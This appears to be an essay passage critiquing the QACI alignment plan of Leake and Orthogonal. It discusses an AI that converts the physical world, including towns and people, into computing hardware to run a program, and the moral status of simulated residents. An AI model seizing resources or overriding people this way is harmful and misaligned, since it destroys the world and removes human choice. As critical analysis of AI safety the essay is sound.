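Mild optimisation would significantly change Leake's scheme. A quantiliser with the goal of running W, and a base distribution of what ordinary engineers do, would rent some servers and leave the physical town intact. But it would also do nothing to stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI later, and stopping that was one of Leake's main reasons for wanting an AI that runs the program whatever the consequences.

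### Turning the world into hardware

Leake accepts that the outer AI would turn the physical world into computing hardware, partly because she thinks a very powerful AI would transform the world in any case. She also worries about what she calls the problem of "facebook AI" destroying the world six months later, meaning that a careful group might build a well-behaved AI and a careless company might then build a lethal one. An AI that had already taken all the resources for its program would leave nothing for a rival to use. She hopes people would be satisfied with deciding what ran on the hardware.

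The AI would have no reason to leave even a small part of the world alone. A town with a mass of ten million tonnes is about one part in 600 trillion of the Earth. If the AI's objective counts steps of W, converting the town would still add a few steps, and the objective places no value on keeping the town as it is.

To write in an exception for the town, the designers would need an exact definition of a physical place and of what counts as disturbing it. Leake chose a program as the goal partly to avoid such definitions. The exception would be even harder to write in Kosoy's theory, because its losses refer only to computations. If minds are programs, the designers could ask the AI to keep the residents' minds running, but the AI could do that in a simulation and still take the town apart.

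An AI that only has to complete one run has less to gain from extra hardware, though it can always use more to make completion a little more certain. An AI that pursues R's rule for judging towns needs only enough hardware to work out what R returns and act on it, because the rule is about the real town. The loss of the physical world is therefore a drawback specific to open-ended execution objectives, and many readers would see it as a reason to prefer indirect normativity.

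One commenter on Leake's proposal had always assumed that everyone would end up living as uploads, and had never considered that people might care about the physical world itself. The commenter thought "bioconservatives" obviously would, but expected them to lose. Many other people would object, including anyone who wants forests and animals to exist whether or not somebody is there to enjoy them, and anyone who thinks an upload of them would be somebody else. Some people would gladly move into W but would still object because they think nobody has the right to make that choice for eight billion others.

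W differs from Nozick's experience machine, whose user is alone with a delusion. If W's residents are people, they have real neighbours, and a resident who founds a clinic has really helped somebody. Someone who would refuse the machine might still refuse W.

### The people inside

Philosophers disagree about whether W's residents are people. Chalmers thinks the right computation would be enough for a mind, while Searle and Bishop deny it. If Chalmers is right, it's hard to see why a resident's pain should count for less than that of someone outside the computer. If Searle is right, the AI will have killed everyone on Earth to run a detailed simulation in which nobody experiences anything.

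Nobody has a test that could settle this before the AI starts work, so a designer must decide without knowing. Suppose she gives Chalmers's view a probability of 10 per cent, and the hardware could support a thousand times as many lives as the Earth does. The expected number of lives is then 100 times the present number, and a designer who simply maximises that number will go ahead, accepting a 90 per cent chance of ending all human experience. Most people would find this monstrous. She could resist the calculation by holding that we owe more to existing people than to people we might create, in which case most of the thousandfold increase doesn't count.

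If the residents do have experiences, some goal-programs would be terrible to live in even if they eventually worked. Leake's elves may be unable to judge a world until people have lived in it for a while. In the earlier search example, nearly a trillion bad worlds could therefore have inhabitants before the elves rejected them, and discarding a world would end every life in it.

Leake has also suggested simulating the Earth to recover everyone who has lived here, and thinks quantum computers might make this possible. To reach the people of today, the simulation would have to run through past plagues and famines. Kosoy holds that exact copies count only once, in which case an exact repeat adds no suffering. Anyone who thinks torturing a second, identical person is a second wrong will find that very hard to accept.

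R raises a smaller version of the same problem. A researcher might volunteer to have a copy of herself work inside R for a thousand years, but the copy could change her mind after two weeks, and nobody outside could let her out. R's text would therefore have to include from the beginning the copy's right to stop work or end her own simulation, and a way for the residents to add protections the designers hadn't thought of.

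### Orthogonal's bet

Orthogonal's 2023 theory of change gives a reason to pursue this plan despite its drawbacks. It starts with a story in which the world survives powerful AI and works backwards to what that outcome requires. Leake concluded that it requires an AI with a goal that stays good however capable the AI becomes. She did not expect government regulation to provide more than a few extra years.

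She did not expect the plan to save more than half of all possible futures, or perhaps even a tenth, but she thought it would account for most of the futures in which humanity survived. That is a coherent reason to work on a plan that is unlikely to succeed, if one shares her view that the alternatives are even less likely to work. Orthogonal would use existing AI to help design the new system, and might eventually ask the large AI companies to merge and help build it.

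One reader wanted evidence at a smaller scale, arguing that a robust method should work first on easier goals, such as making as many diamonds as possible, and should fail gently when the AI is weak. A member of Orthogonal answered that QACI now scored actions instead of whole worlds, so a weaker AI might return something modest, such as readable advice on how to get through the dangerous period. The member added that diamonds were a harder goal, because a definition of "diamond" has to survive changes in our understanding of physics, while QACI only has to locate a file. The reply shows how a weak AI could be useful, but not how anyone would check that the AI had understood the formula before relying on its advice.

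When Leake founded Orthogonal as a European non-profit in 2023, she expected significant progress within "months to years". One reader of the announcement already regretted how little discussion the research attracted. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists one output from the QACI work that year, a post about priors that hostile agents couldn't exploit, and $55,000 of announced funding. It found no published critiques, probably more because few people had engaged with QACI than because the work was strong.

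In March 2026 Orthogonal's donation page was still up, with the founding text and its hopes of rapid progress, and Leake's profile still listed her as head of research. A month later, the post at the top of Leake's list was about malign priors, apparently the one from 2024. The organisation had not visibly closed, but its public work on QACI seems to have nearly stopped. Some work may be out of public view, since Orthogonal treated locked posts as a reasonable default for sharing its research, and Leake has unlisted some of her posts for fear that people would be careless with dangerous ideas.

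Orthogonal's published posts deal mostly with the AI's goal. Their index, *the QACI alignment plan table of contents*, has headings for locating data in the world, long reflection, the formula and the metaethics behind it. One heading covers how a formally aligned AI would run over time, but none covers how to build one.
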